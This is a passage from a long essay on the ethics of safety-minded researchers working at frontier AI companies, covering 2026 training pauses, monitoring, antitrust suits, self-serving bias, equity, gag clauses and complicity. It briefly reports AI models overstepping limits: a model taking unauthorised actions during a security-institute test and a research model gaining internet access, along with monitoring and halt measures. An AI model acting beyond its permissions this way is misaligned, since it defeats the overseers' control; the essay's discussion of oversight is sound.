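Employees can also influence a company by leaving it. Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI by August, including its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. He was guessing from outside the company, but talent is scarce enough that management could hardly have ignored the possibility. Leaving gives influence only to staff whom the company would struggle to replace.

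Anthropic's pause follows a similar pattern. The company linked it to two incidents in late July. In one of them, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. In mid-August the company had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. But it had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, before the July incidents and the letter. That month it had also revealed that its Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. The model's capabilities seem to have prompted the reassignment, although a company with fewer worried staff might have responded to the same results by expanding its sales team instead.

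Comparing companies suggests that cyber incidents contributed to the pauses but were not the only cause. Axios reports that every major AI company had disclosed such incidents that summer, but by early September only OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed pauses. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of staff concern, however, because the incidents differed in severity and staff at Google and Meta had also signed the letter.

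### What the pauses changed

OpenAI's August pause covered only reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, while smaller training runs and product work continued. The company's largest planned run was still on hold when it announced the pause, but ten days later it began training a model stronger than Astra. Even a full two-week delay to AGI would have cut the risk by less than 0.08 percentage points, at the rate of 2 percentage points per year used for the nine-hour estimate. The pause mattered more for the work it allowed. OpenAI extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations that use tools on its stronger models, which took roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also told its teams to pause a run if they could not rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes.

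These measures did not prevent another failure. In September a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The second pause was broader than the first and came faster. OpenAI appears to be learning from its accidents, as a safety-minded employee would hope, though the accidents themselves prompted most of the changes.

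OpenAI has also started to use safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks that other safety-critical industries rely on. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November it required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release.

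A change like this gives concerned researchers regular work, because people have to write the argument and find its flaws. By late 2026 a worried engineer at OpenAI could point to a missing document, where in 2024 the engineer could only complain about a training run. The weakness is that the company judges its own case. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot programme appears much more restrictive. Adler, who now runs a non-profit on AI standards, called the summer's pauses a good first step but said the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", along with preventive controls that still seemed to be missing.

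### Agreeing to slow down

Chief executives now sound much like their worried staff. In June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident, Amodei wrote that governments should be able to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). On 12 September he published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Coxon's resignation five days before the essay may have affected its timing or tone, but is unlikely to have created the position. Anthropic had already called for a pause mechanism in June, and around the start of September it had said that it would soon explain how it meant to contribute to pacing.

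It is less clear what the chief executives agreed to. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed shared standards and independent auditors but said that pacing does not mean stopping. In the two-company example, a company has to be able to recognise when its rival slows down. If each chief executive can count their company's current speed as pacing, the others cannot tell from the agreement whether that company will slow down.

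Within a week, on 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them in a federal court in California, on behalf of all such subscribers. They argue that rivals who agree to develop AI more slowly than they would under competition harm consumers, who get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but object to what they call the "shortcut" of agreeing to slow down together.

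This distinction is awkward for a company in the position of the two-company example. It can lawfully slow down alone, but by its own estimate that would be dangerous. The risk would fall if the companies slowed down together, which the plaintiffs say is illegal. The companies may win, but lawyers who expect more suits will probably still advise executives to say less to one another. That would leave companies relying on vague public statements, which are a poor basis for trust.

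The suit may also make staff more cautious. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs cite the July letter as an early sign of the alleged coordination, so more than a thousand employees have had their signatures used as evidence against their employers. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety, while Altman said the companies need not wait for one. The lawful route to an agreement therefore depends on the government, which did not want to help. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

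OpenAI has continued to propose rules. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November under the names of Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company specified neither the first threshold nor the evidence needed to pass it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI did suggest a common measure of progress, based on how well a model predicts text, and companies need such a measure to check one another's pace. But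 a rival could not yet tell from the proposal when OpenAI would stop.

A rough calculation shows how much influence concerned staff would need to offset the risk their work adds. Take the illustrative field of 5,000 researchers who are five years from AGI, and suppose that the 1,324 signatories are average members of it. Without them, reaching AGI would take 6.8 years. If each year sooner adds 2 percentage points of risk, their work adds 3.6 points. In the two-company example, risk falls by 15 points if both companies slow down instead of racing, so the signatories would have to raise the chance of that change by 24 percentage points to offset the risk they add. If others would have done 80 percent of their work anyway, about 4 points would be enough.

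An increase of 24 points is far more than the record supports. An increase of four points is believable for a group that includes chief executives and chief scientists, because rivals can infer from their signatures what their companies might do. Signatories who do safety research also have less harm to make up for. An ordinary capabilities engineer is in a worse position than the group's average. The letter would have had the same effect with the other 1,323 names alone, but the engineer's work on the next model still brings AGI slightly closer.

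## How working inside affects judgement, speech and public trust

An engineer with little influence now may expect more in a few years, after a promotion or when a crisis makes managers listen. Häggström also expected the benefit of his work to come later. Such a plan works only if the engineer is still worried and free to speak by then, and has not spent the years between making the company look safer than it is. If a worried employee has a 10 percent chance each year of ceasing to worry, the chance of still being worried after five years is 59 percent. A plan to use influence after five years therefore loses about two-fifths of its expected value, without counting any other risks.

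### When the argument suits the person making it

The influence argument supports a choice that many researchers already want to make, and Häggström admitted that he might be deluding himself. The argument may still be sound, but its acceptance by someone who benefits from it is weak evidence that it is. Suppose a disinterested person would accept the argument 90 percent of the time if it were sound and 20 percent of the time if it were not. An observer who started at even odds and learned that this person had accepted it should think it about 82 percent likely to be sound. If the person wanted the job, and so would accept an unsound argument 60 percent of the time instead of 20, the observer should think it only 60 percent likely to be sound.

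In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with several colleagues, measured how a stake in the outcome affects judgement. In their experiments, two players, a plaintiff and a defendant, read the same 27 pages of evidence from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. Each player guessed what a judge had awarded, with a reward for accuracy, and then the pair had half an hour to agree on a settlement. Every five minutes without agreement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. Plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants'. Psychologists call this self-serving bias.

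*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) tested when the bias sets in by telling some players which side they were on before they read the file, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. Pairs who knew their roles from the start disagreed more about the award, took longer to settle and failed to settle more often, according to Landeo's *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (2014). Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), explain the hypothesis behind the design: people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. According to the notes, each $10,000 in the case was worth one dollar to the players, so the whole dispute was worth only about ten dollars.

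*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) later tested a remedy with 49 pairs of business students, who negotiated the same case. In the 26 pairs that negotiated as usual, the two sides' guesses were on average $21,783 apart, and 35 percent of the pairs failed to settle. The other 23 pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their guesses were on average $4,676 apart, and 4 percent failed to settle. In the team's earlier work, just telling players about the bias had made no difference. Those players expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

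The true effect is probably smaller than these studies suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the role experiment in a computer laboratory. Players who knew their role first were again less likely to settle, but the difference was so much smaller that the statistical analysis favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication successful, and attributed the failures to settle to players who gave too much weight to their own side's legal arguments. Kaplan and Ruffle, in *The Self‐serving Bias and Beliefs about Rationality*, found very limited support for the bias after controlling for strategic behaviour, though they measured beliefs about how rational other people are. Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, repeated a different study of self-serving beliefs with a larger sample and found, if anything,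 a bias in the opposite direction.

There is still fairly good reason to expect some bias at an AI company. Babcock and colleagues predicted it for complex cases with ambiguous evidence, and few questions are as ambiguous as whether the next training run is safe. Professional experience may not reduce the bias much. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports it in real contract talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Earlier research summarised in Stark and Milyavsky's *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* found that lawyers and law students tend to be overconfident when they represent someone else. An employee who argues for a company all day may therefore become biased towards it even without owning a stake in it.

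Unlike the players in these experiments, researchers choose their side, so much of the bias may operate before they start work, while they are deciding whether to apply. Roles can also bias people outside the companies. Someone who earns a living by warning about AI would find it awkward to conclude that the danger is small.

The experiment on roles suggests an easy precaution, which is to study the evidence and write down a view of it before taking the job. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did roughly this. He spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it writing about the risks of AI, before joining Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the document that describes how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he says he feels lucky to have formed and published many of his main views before working for an AI company, and intends to stay in contact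 with people who disagree. But he declines to promise that he will never move closer to his new colleagues' views, since they may be right. That is reasonable, but if he comes to think that the danger is smaller, neither he nor his readers will easily know whether he has learned something or adapted to his surroundings. It would help if he stated in advance what evidence would change his mind.

A worried employee could also use the other remedy and write down, say once a year, the best reasons for thinking the job does harm. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works for people who have spent years in a role instead of half an hour. Landeo says self-serving bias generally resists attempts to remove it, which is more pessimistic than the drop from 35 to 4 percent suggests. Good intentions are an even weaker safeguard. Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, describe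 a study in which people investigated a cheating case on behalf of either a university or a student. Their roles biased their judgement even though the experimenters had told them to be fair and objective. Companies that ask their own staff to judge objectively whether a model is dangerous should expect similar bias.

### Should safety staff own shares?

Pay gives employees a reason to keep their jobs, and shares also give them a reason to want the company to do well. Anthropic's shares have had a public price since its flotation in November 2026. Someone with $4 million in Anthropic shares would lose $400,000 if a long training pause cut the share price by a tenth.

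In the comments under Carlsmith's essay, one reader asked why he felt comfortable taking any equity. The reader thought anyone evaluating Claude's character should first make sure they would not lose huge sums if the evaluation suggested that further training was unsafe. The reader would also have liked him to sell his shares in other AI companies, but thought equity in an employee's own company was a far more serious conflict, because employees have much more influence over its value.

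An Anthropic employee who holds equity replied that the equity hardly affected their decisions. They had made a legally binding pledge to give half of it to charity, and couldn't remember thinking about its value when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. They believed that colleagues and friends distort people's views far more, and guessed that living in Berkeley or San Francisco matters at least ten times as much as equity. Another reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to be convinced, and named some biases they did recognise in themselves, including the appeal of a secure, high-status job and of having inside knowledge.

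The critics have the stronger argument about introspection, since the players whom Babcock and colleagues had warned about the bias also felt immune to it. The employee may well be right that social pressure is stronger, though nobody has measured either effect inside an AI company. But that is a reason to guard against social pressure as well, and one participant argued that staff should both refuse equity and have an explicit plan for handling the influence of the people around them.

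Participants also disagreed about how owning equity affects an employee's credibility. A warning may carry more weight when it goes against the speaker's financial interest, and colleagues may listen more readily to someone who stands to lose as much as they do. Equity helps less with people outside the company, because many of them already believe that talk of extinction is good for business and so can't tell whether the warning goes against the speaker's financial interest.

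Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. Besides biasing what employees believe, he wrote, equity can give them a financial interest in decisions that are bad for the world. He still planned to accept the equity for the time being, because he could give the money to good causes and because he also cared about security, freedom and his family. He would keep reviewing the decision, and might give up the shares if his influence over safety decisions grew. In the meantime he meant to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value, although this would not affect the $400,000.

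He was less sure what rule companies should adopt. Paying everyone in cash would remove this particular conflict. Paying only safety staff in cash would also work, provided their total pay stayed comparable. But if safety staff simply gave up their shares, the people a safety-minded company most needs to attract would take a very large pay cut, and researchers who care about both safety and money would have more reason to choose capabilities jobs.

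Giving shares away changes the conflict without removing it. According to another employee in the discussion, Anthropic adds three dollars for each dollar that relatively early employees donate, on up to half their equity, and matches later employees' donations one-for-one on up to a quarter. The table shows what a 10 percent fall in the share price would cost someone who starts with $4 million in shares, assuming the match moves with the price.

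| Arrangement | Employee loses | Charities lose |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all the shares | $400,000 | Nothing |
| Pledges a quarter, matched one for one | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Pledges half, matched three for one | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Takes cash instead of shares | Nothing | Nothing |

If an employee cares more about the charities than about a bigger house, a more generous pledge gives them a stronger interest in the share price. The employee who had pledged half admitted that donations still create bias, but added that their own pledge barely changed the incentive because so many colleagues supported the same causes. The same is true of each of those colleagues, so any one of them who refused equity would still have a charitable motive for wanting Anthropic to succeed.

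The flotation makes it easier for staff to remove a conflict of interest by selling their shares. Before it, they could sell only when the company arranged an opportunity, whereas holders of listed shares can usually sell on the market once any lock-up period ends. But insider-trading law generally forbids selling on important information that the company hasn't published, so a researcher who discovers that an unreleased model is dangerous may have to keep the shares until the news is public. A safety evaluator who wants to be free of the conflict should therefore sell on a schedule fixed well in advance.

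A company or charity can also let someone keep a financial stake and limit their authority instead. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he wrote that he had a significant conflict of interest "that isn't going away" and that his new role would give him no authority over grants. He saw little point in his wife selling all her shares, because he still could not claim to be impartial about a company she runs. Many friendships would create the same problem. But if a frontier company removed everyone with a conflict from its safety decisions, hardly anyone would be left to make them.

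### What staff may say

Equity can also keep people quiet after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements contained non-disparagement terms, a promise not to criticise the company. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the reporter, Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement, as saying that it bound people for life and that even admitting it existed was a breach. Getahun explains in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that people who refused to sign could have lost vested equity, equity they had already earned. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. A threat like this can work even if the company never carries it out, because people sign to avoid losing their equity.

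Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit after losing trust in OpenAI's leaders, took on no further confidentiality obligations when he left, according to *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*. Few employees can afford to risk most of their savings for the right to criticise a former employer, so the public cannot count on many others to do the same.

Secrecy made the terms more damaging, because outsiders could misread silence as approval. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be reckless or careful, and then sees ten safety researchers leave without complaint. If people can speak freely, each has a 30 percent chance of speaking out about a reckless company. The observer should then lower the estimated chance of recklessness from 50 percent to about 3 percent. If a secret agreement has cut each person's chance of speaking to 2 percent, the estimate should fall only to about 45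 percent. An observer who doesn't know about the agreement will think the company far safer than the evidence warrants.

OpenAI backed down within days. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and that it was releasing most of them from the terms. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI fallout* pointed out that "most" does not mean everyone, and that anyone still bound could not say so. Public pressure worked here, but only after somebody revealed the terms. Anthropic had a similar problem, since Carlsmith includes secret non-disparagement agreements in a list of public controversies about the company.

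Other limits on speech are better justified, because companies have real secrets and some details of dangerous capabilities should stay private. Carlsmith negotiated his own terms before he joined Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to write publicly about his work there, such as his work on Claude's guiding document. He can otherwise write freely about AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself and keeps the communications staff informally updated about what he plans to write. These terms are generous by the standards of 2024, and the essay is some evidence that they work. In it he gives a double-digit probability that the technology built by companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's future, and writes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

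But the approval rule covers the subject on which Carlsmith will have the most to tell the public. Someone who joins a frontier company to learn how it really behaves may end up free to discuss other subjects but not what they learned there. Carlsmith also expects informal pressures, extra scrutiny from outsiders as an AI company employee, and a lack of time. He would regard losing the ability to write what he wants as a strong reason to leave. He would find that loss hard to detect, because people rarely notice what they haven't written.

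Employees may also hold back for strategic reasons. Carlsmith thinks that a warning from Anthropic is unusually credible and that the company should therefore be careful about when it raises the alarm. He also doesn't think he has a duty to object publicly every time he disagrees with Anthropic. Both positions are sensible for a single decision, but employees can use them to justify staying silent for a long time, because there will usually be a better moment to speak later.

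The comments on *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* show how hard it is to decide when to blow the whistle. One commenter argued that capabilities engineers make the best whistleblowers because they see more of what a company is building, and because people discount warnings from someone whose whole job is safety. Asked why nobody had yet come forward, the commenter answered that there was nothing to reveal because no existing model was dangerous enough. Remmelt Ellen, who wrote the post, wanted disclosures much earlier, about matters such as copyrighted training data or misuse in hospitals, so that courts and regulators could act before the companies became too powerful. An employee who waits for conclusive evidence of catastrophe may get it too late, but one who speaks early may lose access to the most important evidence.

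Legal protection, such as the whistleblower rules in California's SB 53, makes speaking out less risky but can't restore that access. More encouragingly, Hubinger and Marks could publicly back Coxon's warning while still working at Anthropic. Employees there can evidently speak much more freely than OpenAI's old exit terms would have allowed. But all three were talking about the danger in general, so their example is weak evidence of whether an employee could reveal a specific fault in an unreleased model.

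### Credit that the company has not earned

An honest employee can mislead the public just by working for an AI company. Ellen calls this "safety-washing" and argues that looking serious about safety helps AI companies recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. If he's right, the harm a safety researcher does may have little to do with their own research.

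The nine-hour estimate, in which an average researcher adds about 0.002 percentage points of risk, gives a sense of how large these effects could be. Suppose a respected safety researcher's presence attracts two average engineers who would otherwise have stayed out of AGI research. Together they add 0.004 points. Suppose the researcher's reputation also makes lawmakers slightly more relaxed, so that the chance of a law that would cut the risk by five points falls by a tenth of a percentage point. That adds 0.005 points. These numbers are invented, but the effect on trust could plausibly exceed the effect of the researcher's own technical work. It could also lower the risk, if lawmakers take the researcher's warnings more seriously because they come from inside the industry.

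The wider technology industry has faced a similar charge for years. Ben Green, in his introduction to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), describes "ethics-washing" as using the language of ethics to deflect criticism and resist regulation without committing to ethical behaviour. He cites a review of 36 prominent statements of AI principles, in which the number published each year rose from 2 in 2014 to 16 in 2018. He considers such efforts vague and toothless, too focused on individual engineers, and subordinate to company interests. He counts the founding of OpenAI among the industry's ethics initiatives. In the same collection, Elettra Bietti seeks a middle ground between ethics-washing and "ethics-bashing", because some ethical work in companies is worth having.

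Green recommends asking who gets to define ethics and what difference ethics makes in practice. OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team does badly on that test, because it made the company seem responsible but the company reportedly didn't keep it. The monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 does better, because it changed how staff ran experiments. But in both cases the company decided what counted as enough. Outside evaluators with real access would be a stronger safeguard than OpenAI's restrictive pilot programme.

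Organisations that recommend jobs can also lend credibility to the employers they list. Ellen complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board described jobs at AI companies, including product research engineer, prompt engineer and IT support, as "handpicked" to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems. 80,000 Hours removed a software engineering job that Ellen had flagged, because it looked more focused on capabilities than the original listing had. It kept most of the others and replied that working at a frontier company can be the best step for some readers, even in a role unrelated to safety, and that it listed only jobs consistent with its published guide.

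Ellen answered that many people apply from the listing without reading the guide. He proposed a link to the guide's advice on avoiding harm, placed just above the button that opens each job advertisement. This would take almost no effort, and 80,000 Hours could measure how many people clicked on it. Another reader suggested there might be a "halo effect", in which an organisation known for wanting to do good makes an AI company look better by sending people there. The advice to each applicant might then be correct even if publicly recommending the jobs did harm overall.

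A commenter defended the applicants on the grounds that they are replaceable. If worried people stay away, the company will still advertise its concern for safety, only slightly less convincingly. Ellen said he would rather see less talented, "sketchy-looking people" join. He hopes that if the company looks as dangerous as it is, the public will react by restricting it, while the commenter hopes that more worried staff will make it behave better. Ellen's position makes more sense for someone who expects regulation to arrive in time, because it means accepting a worse company in exchange for a public reaction that may never come.

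Carlsmith answers the charge of false endorsement by saying publicly what he does and does not endorse. He writes that taking the job does signal something, because he feels better about Anthropic's attitude to safety than about some competitors'. But he does not endorse all of its past conduct, he thinks he worries more than its typical employee about AI escaping human control, and he might push harder for regulation. He also writes that Anthropic has a serious chance of helping to cause human extinction, and that everyone who works there should face this.

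Carlsmith's published reasons for joining Anthropic probably help people who read them decide how far his joining should make them trust the company, and most employees don't offer as much. They help less with the much larger number of people who learn only that a well-known writer on AI risk has taken the job. Some of his readers were still uncertain, and one thought the passages in bold gave a very different picture from the rest. Public dissent can also improve a company's image, because a company that lets its staff criticize it looks open and self-critical. Statements reach more people when several senior employees make them at a newsworthy moment, as in September 2026.

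A more demanding version would tie the disagreement to something the company is doing. One commenter pointed out that many Anthropic employees seem to share Carlsmith's views on restraint, but that these views do not appear to guide the company's lobbying. The commenter suggested that staff ask the policy team about this. If employees published the answer, lawmakers would learn whether Anthropic's lobbying reflects the concern they hear from researchers.

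### Too many experts in one company

The false signal grows stronger when many safety researchers choose the same employer. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may already be taking too much of the field's talent. He lists the dangers as groupthink, reluctance to criticise the company, unhealthy competition for status, and too much reliance on a single organisation that might fail. He also sees a benefit in having many colleagues with the same interests. He took the job because he thought it suited him better than work anywhere else, while admitting that he was adding to the problem.

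Each person can have good reasons to join an AI company, and their combined choices can still leave the field in a poor position. Suppose 200 people are able to judge whether a frontier model is safe, and 120 of them work for one company. Only 80 outsiders could check its claims, and some of them will want a job there or have close friends inside. If the 120 share a mistaken belief, the outsiders may defer to them because they are the largest group of experts. If the same 200 people were spread across four companies, a regulator and some universities, they would be less likely to all make the same mistake.

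Concentration also makes it harder to judge whether the company does good. Carlsmith thinks the world would be worse off without Anthropic, but recognises that a fair comparison depends on what its staff would otherwise be doing. Some would be working for OpenAI or Google. Others might be in government or running independent tests, and that lost work isn't recorded anywhere.

Carlsmith recommends that safety-minded people compare Anthropic carefully with charities, governments and other companies before joining. This is a weak safeguard because Anthropic can offer better pay, stronger models and more like-minded colleagues than almost any of them. Funders could make the alternatives more attractive by offering outside researchers higher salaries and more computing power. But a growing share of that funding may come from Anthropic employees, as they sell shares they have pledged to charity.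 An independent evaluator whose budget depends on Anthropic's share price would have much the same conflict of interest as the staff it was evaluating.

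## Whether good aims permit taking part in a dangerous project

In 2014, Häggström would have accepted joining an AI company if it did more good than harm, even after counting what the job may do to a researcher's judgement. But one of the best-known arguments against judging an act only by its overall results is about a scientist who is offered a job.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams published the example in 1973, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that if he refuses, the post will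 go to a rival who has no scruples and would pursue the research with greater zeal. The older man is making the offer partly because that zeal alarms him.

Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, seems to imply that George should accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons would develop more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong and disliked how easily utilitarians reach it. They hold George as responsible for what the rival would do as for his own actions, so his opposition to the weapons is only one preference among many, and the rival's enthusiasm is enough to outweigh it. Williams believed that a person's deepest commitments cannot be treated this way. Someone who has to drop them whenever other people's plans change the calculation no longer acts on their own convictions, which is what he meant by a loss of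 integrity. He did not think integrity always outweighs consequences. In a companion example, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, and Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot.

A utilitarian can reply that the people the weapons would kill have commitments too, and that it would be hard to explain to them why George's should come first. This reply is powerful if George's presence makes a large and certain difference. But a real applicant seldom knows who would take the job instead or how hard that person would work, and an applicant who wants the job has a motive to imagine a zealous rival. 80,000 Hours recommends some jobs at AI companies, but it is closer to Williams on this point. It sees a strong common-sense case against doing work that is harmful overall, even if someone else would do it otherwise.

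George and an AGI researcher would do good in different ways. George only has to develop weapons more slowly than his rival would, without changing anyone's mind. The researcher hopes to change the project, which could do far more good but is much less certain, and this hope gives the researcher a reason to do the job well. George would be in Häggström's position if he planned to work hard on nerve gas for several years so that the director would listen to him about arms control. Described this way, the plan sounds worse than the one Williams rejected.

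Integrity is less of a problem for some AI researchers than it is for George. Häggström enjoyed his work and did not object to AGI as such, provided someone solved the control problem first. A researcher whose deepest commitment is to solving that problem may be acting on that commitment by working where the most capable models are. The integrity objection applies much more strongly to an engineer who believes nobody should train the next model yet but spends every working day training it. That engineer also usually lacks George's excuse of needing the job to support his family, since people whom AI companies want to hire can generally find other work.

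### Complicity

Unlike integrity, which concerns the researcher's own life, complicity concerns what the researcher owes to the people a company endangers. A researcher can be complicit only if the company does something wrong. Causing extinction would obviously be wrong, but exposing people to a serious risk of death without their agreement may be wrong even if nobody is harmed. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the people he put at risk. If AI companies are wronging people in the same way, their staff may already be complicit, whatever happens later.

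Philosophers disagree about what makes someone complicit. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally do their part in it, however little difference that part makes. His example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that the city would have burned much the same if any one of them had been absent. If people were responsible only for the difference they made, hardly any of the airmen would bear responsibility for the deaths. On Kutz's view, an engineer who fixes a fault in a training run is accountable for the company's project because the engineer means to help build the model, even while privately wishing the company would stop.

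In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin argue that complicity requires a contribution that makes or might make a causal difference. The contributor must also know, or be in a position to know, that it helps someone do wrong. The contributor need not share the wrongdoer's purpose, though sharing it increases the blame. Blame also depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely the person acted and how central the contribution was.

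This is awkward for a safety-minded researcher. Häggström's concern about the control problem was supposed to be part of what made his presence valuable, but on Lepora and Goodin's account it also made him more blameworthy for any harm than a careless colleague who had never thought about extinction, because he knew what the work might lead to. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation set off the warnings of September 2026, is a recent example of a researcher in this position. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and that neither company was acting responsibly.

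The table applies these ideas to some typical jobs.

| Job | Contribution to stronger models | Intends to help build them | Knows of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic capabilities engineer | Large | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Worried capabilities engineer | Large | Yes, at work | Yes |
| Alignment researcher at a company | Usually smaller, sometimes large | Not mainly | Yes |
| Security engineer who protects models from theft | Small | Not mainly | Usually |
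| Control researcher at a university | Small, through published methods | No | Yes |

A safety job therefore differs, on both accounts, from a job training more powerful models. 80,000 Hours suggests considering alignment research, information security and writing the rules for safe releases. It argues that such work can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it, and guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance even when it also speeds up AI.

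A safety job title doesn't show whether someone is restraining a dangerous project or helping it. A safety team's tests restrain the project if the company will cancel a release over bad results, but the same tests help the release if the company will go ahead anyway and wants them mainly so that it can publish a reassuring document. Applicants could ask for an example of a launch that safety staff stopped or delayed, and how long the delay lasted.

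Lepora and Goodin hold that other considerations can outweigh complicity. One of their main cases is the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Many of the killers had also fled there, and they controlled the camps and took a share of the aid. Agencies could not feed the refugees without helping the killers regroup. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew, while other agencies stayed. In Lepora and Goodin's view, an agency that stayed could be complicit and still have made the right choice. If they are right, complicity makes Häggström's defence harder to sustain but doesn't refute it.

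### Why a small part still counts

In a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Jonathan Glover argued against the kind of excuse an engineer might give for joining, that one person in thousands contributes next to nothing. He imagined a hundred armed bandits raiding a village of a hundred people, each bandit taking one villager's lunch. The bandits later feel guilty and change their method. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and each bandit now takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the whole.

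Derek Parfit took this further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on five mistakes in moral mathematics. One mistake is to ignore effects because they are tiny or imperceptible. Another is to ignore small chances when the stakes are very high, such as a one-in-a-million chance that a component in a nuclear reactor will fail. A third is to judge each act only by its own effects. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither person makes him worse off, yet together they kill him. An act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

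Parfit's point matters for replaceability. A post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre makes a similar complaint about MacAskill's career advice. It quotes a man with three decades on Wall Street, who was asked how much everyone in mortgage securitisation would have to give to charity to undo the harm they had caused. He answered, "More than they have ever made." Each of those people could have told themselves that someone else would take the job if they didn't. But Parfit's point doesn't imply that everyone who joins a harmful industry acts wrongly, because someone who joins to reduce the total harm isn't acting as the others do.

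Parfit also warned against measuring a person's contribution by dividing the total benefit by the number of people involved. Suppose four rescuers can save a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth person is ready to replace any of the four. One of the four could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. Dividing the total credits that rescuer with 25 lives for staying and ten for leaving, which implies the rescuer should stay. But because the fifth person would step in, all hundred miners survive either way, and the ten people elsewhere die if the rescuer stays.

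Both methods give alarming answers for AI. A 10 percent risk of extinction, roughly the lower end of Hubinger's estimate for the next decade, means 800 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive. Dividing these among 10,000 staff gives 80,000 each. The nine-hour estimate of a single researcher's marginal effect, 0.002 percentage points, gives 160,000 expected deaths for that researcher.

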